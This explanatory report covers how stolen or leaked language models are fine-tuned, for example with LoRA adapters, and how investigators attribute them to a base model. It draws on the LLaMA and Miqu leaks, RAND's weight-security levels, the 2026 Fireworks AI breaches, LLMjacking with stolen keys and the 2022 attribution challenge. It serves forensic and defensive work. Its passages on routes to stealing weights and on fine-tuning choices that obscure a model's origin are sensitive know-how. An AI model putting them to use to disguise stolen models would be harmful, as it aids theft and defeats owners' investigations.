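# Stolen or leaked language models fine-tuned for narrow tasks: how they are adapted and what counts as evidence of their origin

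## Fine-tuning a copied model, and four meanings of attribution

Model attribution means finding out which existing language model underlies a system offered under another name. The question comes up because language models are expensive to make and easy to copy. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them through a public download, a leak or a theft can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to one job, such as summarising contracts or writing product reviews, and put it online without mentioning where it came from. The original developer may then want to know whether the service runs on its model, and so may a regulator or a researcher tracking a propaganda campaign.

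### Weights, base models and adapters

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The model computes these probabilities using billions of learned numbers called *weights*, most of them stored in large rectangular tables (matrices). Training adjusts the weights bit by bit to improve the model's predictions. The software that runs the model is often standard and public, but the weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and change the model without asking its maker.

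Training comes in stages. In *pretraining*, developers start from random numbers and adjust them over a vast body of general text. *Fine-tuning* picks up where an earlier stage stopped and continues on a smaller dataset, here one that fits the model to a single task. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) draws the same line between the two stages, and notes that the second needs so much less computing power that most firms can afford it. The model from which further training starts is the *base model* of the one that comes out. (Researchers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has had pretraining and nothing else. In questions of origin it means whatever the next person started from, which can be a finished chat assistant.)

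The simplest way to fine-tune a model is to update every weight. This changes the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is unwieldy for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method that is now very common, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers, called an *adapter*, alongside them.

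The arithmetic is simple enough to do in full. Take one matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a realistic size for a language model. It holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and represents the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r, called the *rank* of the adapter, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses 8, with matrices of about this width. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 numbers each, and their total of 65,536 is 0.39% of the number in W. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a scaling factor, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes. They fill A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero when training begins and the model behaves exactly like its base until the first adjustment.

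Adding BA can change every entry of W, even though B and A together contain only 0.39% as many numbers as W, because BA is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The two files may therefore differ almost everywhere when compared byte by byte. But each of the 4,096 columns of BA is a mixture of the same eight columns of B, so the change has a very regular structure, though it isn't visible in any single entry.

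An adapter's owner can keep it as a separate file, which is tiny but useless without the base model. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. The owner can also add BA to W and save the sum. The merged model has the same size and shape as the original and runs at the same speed, with no visible division between the original weights and the adapter's changes. An investigator who seizes a server would therefore find an unmodified copy of the base model beside a separate adapter, but only the sum if the adapter had been merged.

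For narrow tasks, LoRA apparently loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning services, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two methods did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapter covered all the layers. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. Adapters did worse when the data held more information than they could store. LoRA also requires less computation. For an N by N matrix and an adapter of rank r, a training pass takes about 3N² multiplications with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA, which is 67% as many when N = 4,096 and r = 8.

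Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can perform equally well but have different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke the weight matrices from each method down into their principal components and found very different structures. The fine-tuning method may therefore leave its own trace, separate from the trace left by the starting model.

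### Why a copier adapts instead of starting over

The best public accounts of training costs come from Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and training records along with the weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the larger, 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, including roughly 47 days for pretraining and its follow-on stages. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

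*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports computing time by stage. Training the 32-billion-weight base model took 1,120,912 chip-hours, or about $2.2 million at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. Turning it into a general instruction-following assistant took another 7,128 chip-hours, which is 0.6% of the base model's total and would cost about $14,000.

The ratio of 157 to 1 somewhat understates the computing needed for fine-tuning because it counts only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that failed runs and experiments made up 82% of the family's total computing. Development took over 91% of the time in each post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining. Applying those shares to the 32-billion-weight model gives a rough ratio of about 45 to 1. Some fine-tuning also takes substantial computing even in the final runs. The version of Olmo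 3 that reasons at length before answering needed 96,561 chip-hours after the shared base, nearly 9% of the base's figure, mostly to generate long practice answers.

But a person who wants a model for one narrow job needs neither a general assistant nor a reasoning model. Thinking Machines' current price list, *Models & Pricing*, charges by the amount of training text. Training on ten million tokens, which would fill about forty thick books and is ample for many narrow tasks, would cost $4.40 on Qwen3-8B, about $41 on Qwen3.8-27B, and $320 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. Those prices are for openly published models on the company's own machines. A thief would be unlikely to upload a stolen model there and would have to rent hardware, but the cost should be of the same order of magnitude for models that fit on hardware the thief can get. Very small adapters cost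 almost nothing to train. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained more than 40,000 of them, and in one of its set-ups an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model took 42 seconds on a single chip, which cost about two cents. At this scale the main expense is the training text, which cost about $120 to generate for another of the paper's experiments.

The case for adapting an existing model is strong, but less so for small models, which have become cheap to train from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) estimates that its 6.9-billion-weight research model cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, including fine-tuning. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-weight model that cost under $6,900 in computing and comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small commercial model from 2024. In *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge*, their account of a 2022 competition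 in tracing models, Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) considered it likely that an adversary's model has a base because training from scratch costs too much. That reasoning still holds for a system with the abilities of a large model, but an investigator examining a small model has to take seriously the possibility that it has no base.

### What carries over from the base

Fine-tuning for one task usually leaves the architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect) unchanged, because the copied weights mostly work only in the architecture they were trained in. The vocabulary usually stays the same too, since each token has its own row of weights. Fine-tuned models also tend to inherit the base model's limits. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) give the example of RoBERTa, an older language model that accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. They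 also expect traces of the pretraining data to persist, such as the events and terms of the period when the developers collected it.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task mostly changes a model's style, format and behaviour on that task and similar ones. A model fine-tuned on insurance letters will produce text that reads like an insurance letter, perhaps even when the prompt is about something else. When it answers questions about chemistry, most of what it gets right or wrong will still come from pretraining.

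That last claim is called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly makes that knowledge usable. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make it measurable. They define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. No one can compute that length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. The researchers built such programs for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using three open models of 3 to 32 billion weights. Some programs that reached strong scores were as short as 151 kilobytes. The weights of a 7-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, take up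 about 14 gigabytes, or some 90,000 times as much.

This number calls for caution for two reasons. First, it depends on the starting point. Models fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the full benefit, and the requirement shrank by orders of magnitude only for models that had already been through general fine-tuning. A copier who obtains a finished assistant is therefore better placed than one who obtains the raw pretrained version. Critics of the hypothesis, whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, make the related point that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a good deal of further training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the later stages add only polish. Second, the number is a ceiling on how much information a task needs, and it doesn't limit how much a training run changes the model. Training too long or too aggressively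 can overwrite far more than the task requires.

Foley and colleagues list choices that make a fine-tuned model harder to match to its base. The fine-tuning data may be very unlike the base model's pretraining data, or may happen to resemble the pretraining data of a different base model, which would lead an investigator to the wrong base. Long training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns new material. I expect narrow fine-tuning usually leaves plenty of traces of the base model, but this isn't guaranteed.

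### The assumptions behind the problem

Whether those traces are enough depends on who is looking and what they can reach. An investigator with *black-box access* can send prompts to the suspect model and read its answers, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens, but cannot see the weights. An investigator with *white-box access* holds the suspect model's weights and can compare them directly with those of a candidate. The scenario that Merkhofer and colleagues set out is a black-box one, and much later work starts from something close to it. Its assumptions, with one addition from Foley and colleagues, are these:

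- The adversary holds a complete copy of some model's weights. The copy may be a stolen proprietary model or an openly published one in a use that its licence forbids.
- The adversary knows how to fine-tune and has data for a particular purpose, but cannot afford to pretrain a comparable model. They need not know how the original developers trained theirs.
- Nobody has hidden or marked anything. The adversary makes no particular effort to disguise the model's origin, and the owner did not plant an identifying mark in it beforehand.
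- The investigator reaches the suspect model only through its public interface, receives text and nothing else, and keeps the number of queries low so as not to alert the operator.
- The investigator has free use of the candidate base models and their documentation.
- The investigator does not know the adversary's fine-tuning data or method. (This is the addition. With that knowledge one could simply repeat the fine-tuning on every candidate and see which result matches.)
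- The true base model may be missing from the list of candidates, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer.

Some of these assumptions favor the investigator. A thief who expects an investigation has a strong reason to disguise the model, so success rates from tests without concealment are probably optimistic. The assumption that the investigator can freely use the candidates holds for anyone when they are public downloads. But if the base is a stolen proprietary model, only its owner, or someone the owner trusts, can make the comparison, and the owner is also the accuser.

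An investigator's access to the candidate base models can also vary. Foley and colleagues consider one investigator who can study these models closely, measure the probability they assign to a given text, and fine-tune more versions of them to practise on, and another who can only send them prompts and read the replies. This access is separate from the investigator's access to the suspect model.

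The last assumption on the list is the most important and the easiest to overlook. Foley and colleagues define attribution as a function f: F → B, which maps each model in a set F of fine-tuned models to one in a set B of base models, and they assume that every model in F comes from one in B. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a method built to this definition always names a base model. If the suspect model was trained from scratch, the method will still return whichever candidate looks most similar, and relying on that result would mean accusing an innocent party of theft.

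### Four claims that a match might support

People who say that they have "attributed" a model can mean at least four different things.

*Derivation* is the claim that the suspect model's weights descend from those of a particular base model. For any two models of the same shape, there is always some difference ΔΦ that turns the first model's weights into the second's, so the existence of such a difference proves nothing. Evidence of derivation has to show that the difference is smaller or more orderly, or the behaviour more alike, than between models with separate histories. Derivation excludes *distillation*, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers and so copies its behaviour without copying its weights.

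An *acquisition* claim is about how the copy changed hands and whether this happened with permission. An *operator* claim is about which person or organisation runs the suspect model. A *text origin* claim is that the suspect model wrote a given text.

Evidence for one kind of attribution may not establish the others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer keeps a model called Heron private, and a website called Briefwell sells summaries of court judgments. Tests show beyond reasonable doubt that the model behind Briefwell descends from Heron. This establishes derivation but not theft, because Briefwell's supplier may hold a licence through a business partner that the developer's lawyers have forgotten about. Suppose the developer then finds server logs showing that an intruder copied Heron in March, and that the copy behind Briefwell is the intruder's. This settles acquisition, but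 the website's owners are not the operator if they only resell access to a machine that someone else runs. If a forged judgment then appears in a newspaper, in prose very like Briefwell's, none of this evidence shows that Briefwell's model wrote it. The original Heron, another descendant of it, or a person imitating the style could have written it.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing models provides evidence of whether one was derived from another. Showing how someone acquired a model depends on contracts, access logs and testimony, while showing who operates it depends on evidence such as hosting records and payments. Tracing a passage to a particular model requires evidence that links the two, preferably a record of the model's output.

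All four differ from the more familiar problem of detecting machine-written text, which means deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a given passage. Detection is already hard. Merkhofer and colleagues cite earlier research in which even trained readers failed to spot machine-made text about 30% of the time. But even a correct detection doesn't identify which of many thousands of models wrote the passage. In a derivation case, nobody disputes that a machine is writing, since the suspect service may advertise the fact, and the investigator can choose the prompts. Text origin is the claim closest to detection. It is arguably the hardest of the four to prove from the text alone, because the investigator has only a finished passage and cannot test its source with further prompts.

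## How weights have got out: LLaMA, Miqu and the breaches of 2026

Few leaks of important models are on the public record. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the world's best, and arguably a second. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA and about a model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu. Both developers had given copies to outsiders, and a recipient passed a copy on, certainly in Miqu's case and very probably in LLaMA's. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in.

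### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It published the code and a paper, but gave the weights only to people who applied for them, mainly academic researchers, under a non-commercial licence. Successful applicants downloaded complete copies to their own machines.

About a week later, someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. In a torrent, everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to other users, so there is no central copy to delete. Nobody has publicly established who uploaded the weights. An approved applicant is the obvious guess, since applying was the only official way to get the files.

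People started building on LLaMA almost immediately. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest model on a laptop. In mid-March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the smallest model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which cost less than $600 to make. Vicuna, a chat model from a group of American universities, followed at the end of the month. When the two teams released their weights, they published only the difference from Meta's, because they weren't licensed to redistribute the originals. Users had to add this difference (the ΔΦ of the previous section) to their own copy of LLaMA, which by then anyone could find. Meta had intended LLaMA for academic researchers, so neither team needed the leak to start its project, but the leak let everyone else use the results.

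Alpaca also shows why derivation and distillation need separate names. Its weights descend from LLaMA, but the Stanford team trained it on 52,000 examples they generated with one of OpenAI's models. A sound test for derivation should therefore identify LLaMA, not OpenAI's model, as Alpaca's origin.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies of the weights or tools for downloading them, but these had little effect on the torrent. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. A commenter on the model-sharing site Hugging Face later claimed, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, that Llama 2 wouldn't exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. The commenter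 gave no evidence, and Meta might have released its models openly anyway.

### Miqu-1-70b, January 2024

The origin of Miqu is better documented, because the head of the company that made the model publicly explained where it came from. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. The same day an anonymous user on 4chan, possibly the same person, posted a link to them. Other users then tried to work out whose model it was.

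The first of their three clues was the prompt format, which the Hugging Face entry described as the same as Mistral's. Developers train a chat model on conversations in which fixed markers show where each turn begins and ends, and the model works best when later prompts use the same markers. Different developers choose different markers, so the format is a clue to who trained the model, but a weak one because anyone can fine-tune a model with Mistral's markers.

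The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist whom VentureBeat quotes, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

The third clue was the quality of Miqu's answers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of users' early tests. In some it beat Mistral Medium, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Few developers could have made a model that good at the time, but high scores cannot show which of them did. None of the three clues comes with a false-positive rate (the share of unrelated models that would also have matched).

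Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the users' guess on X. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had retrained this model from Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers, and finished the pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

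*Quantising* a model means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 35 at half a byte. Another user soon posted a version of Miqu converted back to an unquantised format, which is more convenient for further training, but the conversion could not recover the digits that Mistral had rounded away. In principle, Mistral could therefore compare a suspect model with its unrounded original to tell whether the suspect descends from the leaked files or from some other copy, though enough fine-tuning would probably blur the difference.

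Mensch's account also shows how a correct derivation result can fail to reveal a leak. If Mistral started from Llama 2's weights, as his wording suggests, then a model fine-tuned from Miqu also descends from Llama 2. An investigator who compared that model only with public models might correctly trace it to Llama 2 and take it for one of the many models that people had built on Llama 2 with Meta's permission. Detecting the leak would require a comparison with Mistral's version, which only Mistral and the customers it had given copies to could have made until the end of January 2024.

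No public evidence shows that Mistral used the watermark (a mark that an owner plants in a model to recognise copies) to identify the leaker. Mensch mentioned the two in the same sentence, but neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports a link between them. Mistral had given the model to only a few customers and could have found the source by asking them or checking download records, or the employee could have owned up. Even if Mistral had put a different mark in each customer's copy, the mark would have identified the customer and not the employee.

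Mistral didn't seem to want the files taken down. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". When a user in the thread *Ethical issue(s)* asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral, others replied that they would share it by torrent or upload it again. These threats were credible because each of them needed only one copy to do so.

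### What a match shows before and after a leak

If a test shows that a suspect model descends from one whose weights the developer has kept secret, only a few people could have supplied the copy: the developer's staff, partners or customers who hold the files, and anyone who has broken in. If the operator has no permission to use the model, somebody, not necessarily the operator, stole it or passed it on improperly. The investigator can start with a list of names and the access logs.

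Now suppose the weights leak to the public. As an invented example, 20 parties held copies before the leak, and the investigator has no reason to suspect one more than another. Before the leak, a match gives each party a 1 in 20 probability of being the operator. If 100,000 people then download the files, that probability falls to about 1 in 100,000 for each holder. The test still shows, as reliably as before, that the suspect model descends from the leaked one, but this no longer helps identify the operator.

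How much a match shows about how an operator got the weights depends on the model. LLaMA had licensed users, so a match with it in April 2023 could mean that the operator was an approved researcher, had used the torrent, or had started from a descendant such as Vicuna. Miqu had no public licence, so anyone who ran it in February 2024, apart from Mistral's few customers, almost certainly lacked permission, though that would not connect them to the employee who leaked it.

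After a leak, dates can help narrow the list of possible sources. If someone had saved answers from a service in December 2023 and they matched Miqu, the operator or its supplier must have had the weights before the public did. The exact version can also help. If only an early version of a model has got out, a match with a later, unreleased version still points to someone with inside access. Both arguments need better evidence than a general resemblance to the model family. The saved answers must have reliable dates, and the test must be able to distinguish closely related models.

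### RAND's security levels

The leading developers' current models are still secret, so a match with one of them would be strong evidence of a theft or an improper transfer. Who might be behind it depends on which attackers the developers' defences can stop. RAND's report proposed a scale for this that has become a common reference point. It has five levels, each of which should protect a model's weights against one more class of attacker:

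- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them and put limited effort into any one target.
- Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of states with leading hacking agencies.
- Level 5 should stop the most capable states when the theft is a top priority for them. According to the press release that RAND (2024) issued with the report, some of the measures needed against such states aren't yet feasible.

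To work out what each level requires, the RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from social engineering to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they rated each method's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. A defence against a method is first required at the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using that method. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have a more than 80% chance.

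These figures describe a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary protections, and success means only that the attacker has got closer to the weights. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, so the estimates for the upper levels are less reliable.

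RAND's list includes routes similar to those LLaMA and Miqu took, such as less secure extra copies, outside companies with access, and insiders who cooperate. Its first recommendations are to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and to authorise fewer people. Meta and Mistral had deliberately handed out copies, so their own firewalls could not protect files on customers' computers. RAND also counts distillation as model theft, though a test for derivation should come back negative on a distilled copy.

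### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions, according to the Reuters summary carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

Two other assessments are similar. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It is unclear from the published summaries whether Rosen is also one of the two unnamed people, so her statement may not be independent of theirs. In *Security*, an earlier talk published by the AI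 safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker thought that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4, but made clear that this was a personal guess about something the companies don't disclose.

The best evidence probably comes from Anthropic itself, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to Gupta's summary, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report of August 2026 that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it was investing in stronger protections and didn't believe any leading developer had reached the level required. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports in *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* that OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was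 a priority and that it used several layers of defence. OpenAI's statement doesn't show which level on the scale its defences meet.

RAND's security levels are guidelines, not a compliance regime, so a "Level 3" rating depends on who makes it and how much of the company they have seen. The rating is also a judgement about what the defences could withstand. The Greek business site newmoney's *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic* makes this point about the Financial Times story, which did not establish that anyone had taken a model.

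If the rating is about right, the most likely thieves of a frontier model today are states and well-placed insiders. States have little reason to sell access to what they steal. A state could use the model privately for years, during which investigators would have no suspect model to test.

### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Smaller companies also have weights worth stealing, and often keep them on other companies' servers. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor, was breached twice in October 2026. Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's report on the breaches, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

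In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, an intruder used internal company credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. Fireworks' early bulletin, as summarised in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), reported no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. By 9 November the company had changed its account. For a limited set of customers, it now said, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". ("Secrets" here means passwords and access keys.)

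The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruder used the provider the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job on them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The Russian business site Инк adds that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised information. Bloomberg and Greig don't mention weights in the second breach, and none of these accounts shows that the intruders took a complete, working model.

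They also do not explain what the "incomplete models" were. Fireworks specialises in running open models, so these may have been open models that customers were still fine-tuning. If so, the thief would have gained mainly the customers' changes, perhaps stored as adapters of a few dozen megabytes each, since anyone can download the base models. RAND expects unauthorised copying of frontier models to be easier to notice because they run to terabytes, but an adapter could be copied out in seconds.

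On the same reading, the theft would be harder to prove. Suppose the stolen adapter was built on a public Qwen model, and a rival service later used it. A test that compared the service with public base models would identify Qwen as its base, and the rival could truthfully reply that many others use Qwen too. The victim would have to show that the service shares the changes made by the victim's own fine-tuning, which is a much finer distinction.

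So far the known harm comes from stolen keys and personal data. Инк reports that the intruder at Cursor used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension, and that Uber, another affected company, told nearly 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group. Greig connects both breaches to a wider run of *LLMjacking*, in which criminals use stolen keys to run models at the victim's expense or resell the access. The security firm Wiz followed two such victims, according to Infobae. One stolen key was used for about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, and another for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, though more than a third of those may have failed. At list prices, the two cases cost more than $100,000 in total.

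LLMjacking can mislead an investigator who has only black-box access. A cheap, unfamiliar service might answer exactly like a well-known private model without anyone having copied the weights, because its operator is forwarding every prompt to the real model through a stolen key. Before concluding that a model has leaked, the developer should check its own logs for the investigator's test prompts.

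### Claude Mythos and the missing confirmed theft

The best-known incident of 2026 also involved access to a model, not possession of it. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the training start-up Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

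The article describes people using the model and doesn't mention anyone copying its weights, although the headline calls this a leak of the model. The group could send prompts and read answers, but without the weights they could not fine-tune the model on their own machines or keep using it after Anthropic closed the connection. They could have saved the answers and trained another model on them, though Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't report this.

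No one has publicly confirmed a case of intruders breaking into a leading AI company and taking the full weights of a frontier model. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China had already breached it. He inferred this from how easy the access was and cited no evidence of a theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND's researchers point out that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer might therefore first learn of a theft by noticing that someone else's model behaves too much like its own.

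## The 2022 Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge

In 2022, a developer who suspected that someone else's service ran on its model had no general way to check. That August, a group of companies and research bodies held a public competition to find methods. Contestants received access to twelve anonymous fine-tuned models and a list of twelve possible base models, and had to match each anonymous model to its base using only the text it produced. The best of the thirteen teams matched seven correctly.

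The organisers included the security company Robust Intelligence, the research organisation MITRE, Hugging Face and Microsoft. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the ML Model Attribution Challenge* (2022) describes their scenario, in which a "naive adversary" has stolen a language model and fine-tuned it for a specific task. The owner planted no mark in the model beforehand, and the adversary doesn't try to hide the model's origin.

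The challenge used public models rather than stolen ones. The listed base models and the fine-tuned models were all free downloads from Hugging Face. The makers of the fine-tuned models had published them there under their own names, which the organisers removed. Using public models made the competition cheap and legal, but it also let contestants study every candidate for as long as they liked, which an outsider can't do when the stolen model is secret.

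### Why the organisers wanted attribution

The organisers worried mainly that people would fine-tune language models to produce misinformation in bulk for propaganda. They hoped that an investigator who knew the base model behind a campaign could predict what the campaign would write next. Merkhofer and colleagues add, in the organisers' report, that identifying the base model might expose the theft of a private model or a breach of an open model's licence. It would also tell the investigator about the adversary's model, such as its likely size, training data and weaknesses, and might give clues to the adversary's affiliations.

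Identifying the base model is most likely to help with learning about the model itself, since this works for any base. It gives few clues to the operator's affiliation when the base is public, as all the competition's bases were. For example, almost anyone could be behind a campaign that runs on GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019.

Deepesh Chaudhari, who founded the challenge, had a more ambitious view of attribution. A later essay by Chaudhari compared it to nuclear forensics, in which laboratories trace seized material to its source, and imagined telling the people behind a bot attack, "We have traced this attack back to you". Saying that would require evidence of who operated the bots, but a match with a base model is evidence only of which model theirs was derived from. Tracing an attack to GPT-2, for example, leads to OpenAI, not to the attacker. Chaudhari concedes that AI is much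 easier to get than nuclear technology, which weakens the comparison a good deal.

### The rules and what they imitate

Contestants knew the anonymous models only by number and had black-box access to them, like outside users of a commercial service. They could send any prompt through the organisers' interface and received a continuation without token probabilities.

The interface also fixed the *temperature*, which controls how random the text is, at 3.0. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the probabilities the model learned. Raising T to 3 is equivalent to taking the cube root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A token that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely, so unlikely tokens turn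 up far more often and two answers to the same prompt can differ widely.

In a real case, the operator also chooses the sampling settings, and the investigator cannot change them. But services usually run at a temperature of about 1 or less, so the challenge's setting of 3.0 was harsh. Some published answers from the anonymous models are still quite coherent, perhaps because the interface also limited sampling to the most probable tokens, as text-generation software commonly does.

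The interface counted prompts to the anonymous models, since a real investigator would want to send few, but the count only broke ties. A team with seven right answers after a million prompts would have beaten a team with six after a hundred, so contestants had little reason to limit their prompts if they thought more would help.

Prompts to the base models did not count against contestants, who could also download the models, read their documentation and measure the probabilities they assigned to any text. Any investigator can do the same with candidate base models that are public.

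Finally, the organisers warned that the two lists might not match one to one. A guaranteed one-to-one match would have let contestants rule out each base once they had matched it, and infer the last pair from the other eleven. GPT-2 was the base of two anonymous models, and another anonymous model had no base on the list. Two of the twelve listed bases must have had no descendant, since the eleven models with a listed base came from only ten of them. Merkhofer and colleagues mention one of the two, OPT-350M. *A Solution to The Model Attribution Challenge*, Nguyen's write-up of the third-placed entry, prints the full list, and the other unused base is Multilingual-MiniLM.

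### Results

The first round ran for five weeks, until 16 September 2022. The winner, a student named Pranjal Aggarwal, got seven models right with 1,212 prompts, or about 100 per model. Three other teams got six right, with 168, 244 and 1,084 prompts. An automatic method that the organisers built to gauge the difficulty also got six right, but it needed 500,000 generated texts.

Together the teams found 50 of a possible 156 correct pairs, or 32%. Someone who picked at random from the twelve bases and "none" would get about one model right on average. A guesser would get six or more right only about once in 8,000 tries, so a score of six is very unlikely to be luck. Three right answers are weaker evidence of skill, because a guesser would get three or more about 6% of the time, and with thirteen teams it would not be surprising if one did.

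Sending more prompts didn't obviously help. The team that sent the most, 13,825, attributed four models correctly, while the runner-up attributed six with 168. Another team got three right with twelve prompts, enough for one per model, and one team got one model right without sending any.

Scores varied much more between models than between the leading teams. The subjects in this table come from the names of the fine-tuned models, and the sizes come from Nguyen.

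| Subject of fine-tuning | True base | Weights in base (millions) | Teams correct (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | CodeGen-350M | 350 | 9 |
| Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | XLNet | 110 | 9 |
| "Zen" | BLOOM-2b5 | 2,500 | 7 |
| Stories from Reddit | GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 5 |
| Persuasive dialogue | DialoGPT-large | 774 | 4 |
| Tolkien | GPT-Neo-125M | 125 | 4 |
| Fiction | GPT-J-6B | 6,053 | 4 |
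| Film reviews from IMDb | GPT-2 | 117 | 4 |
| Commonsense explanations | DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 2 |
| Beatles lyrics | BLOOM-350M | 350 | 1 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | None on the list | – | 1 |
| Research papers on COVID-19 | GPT-2 | 117 | 0 |

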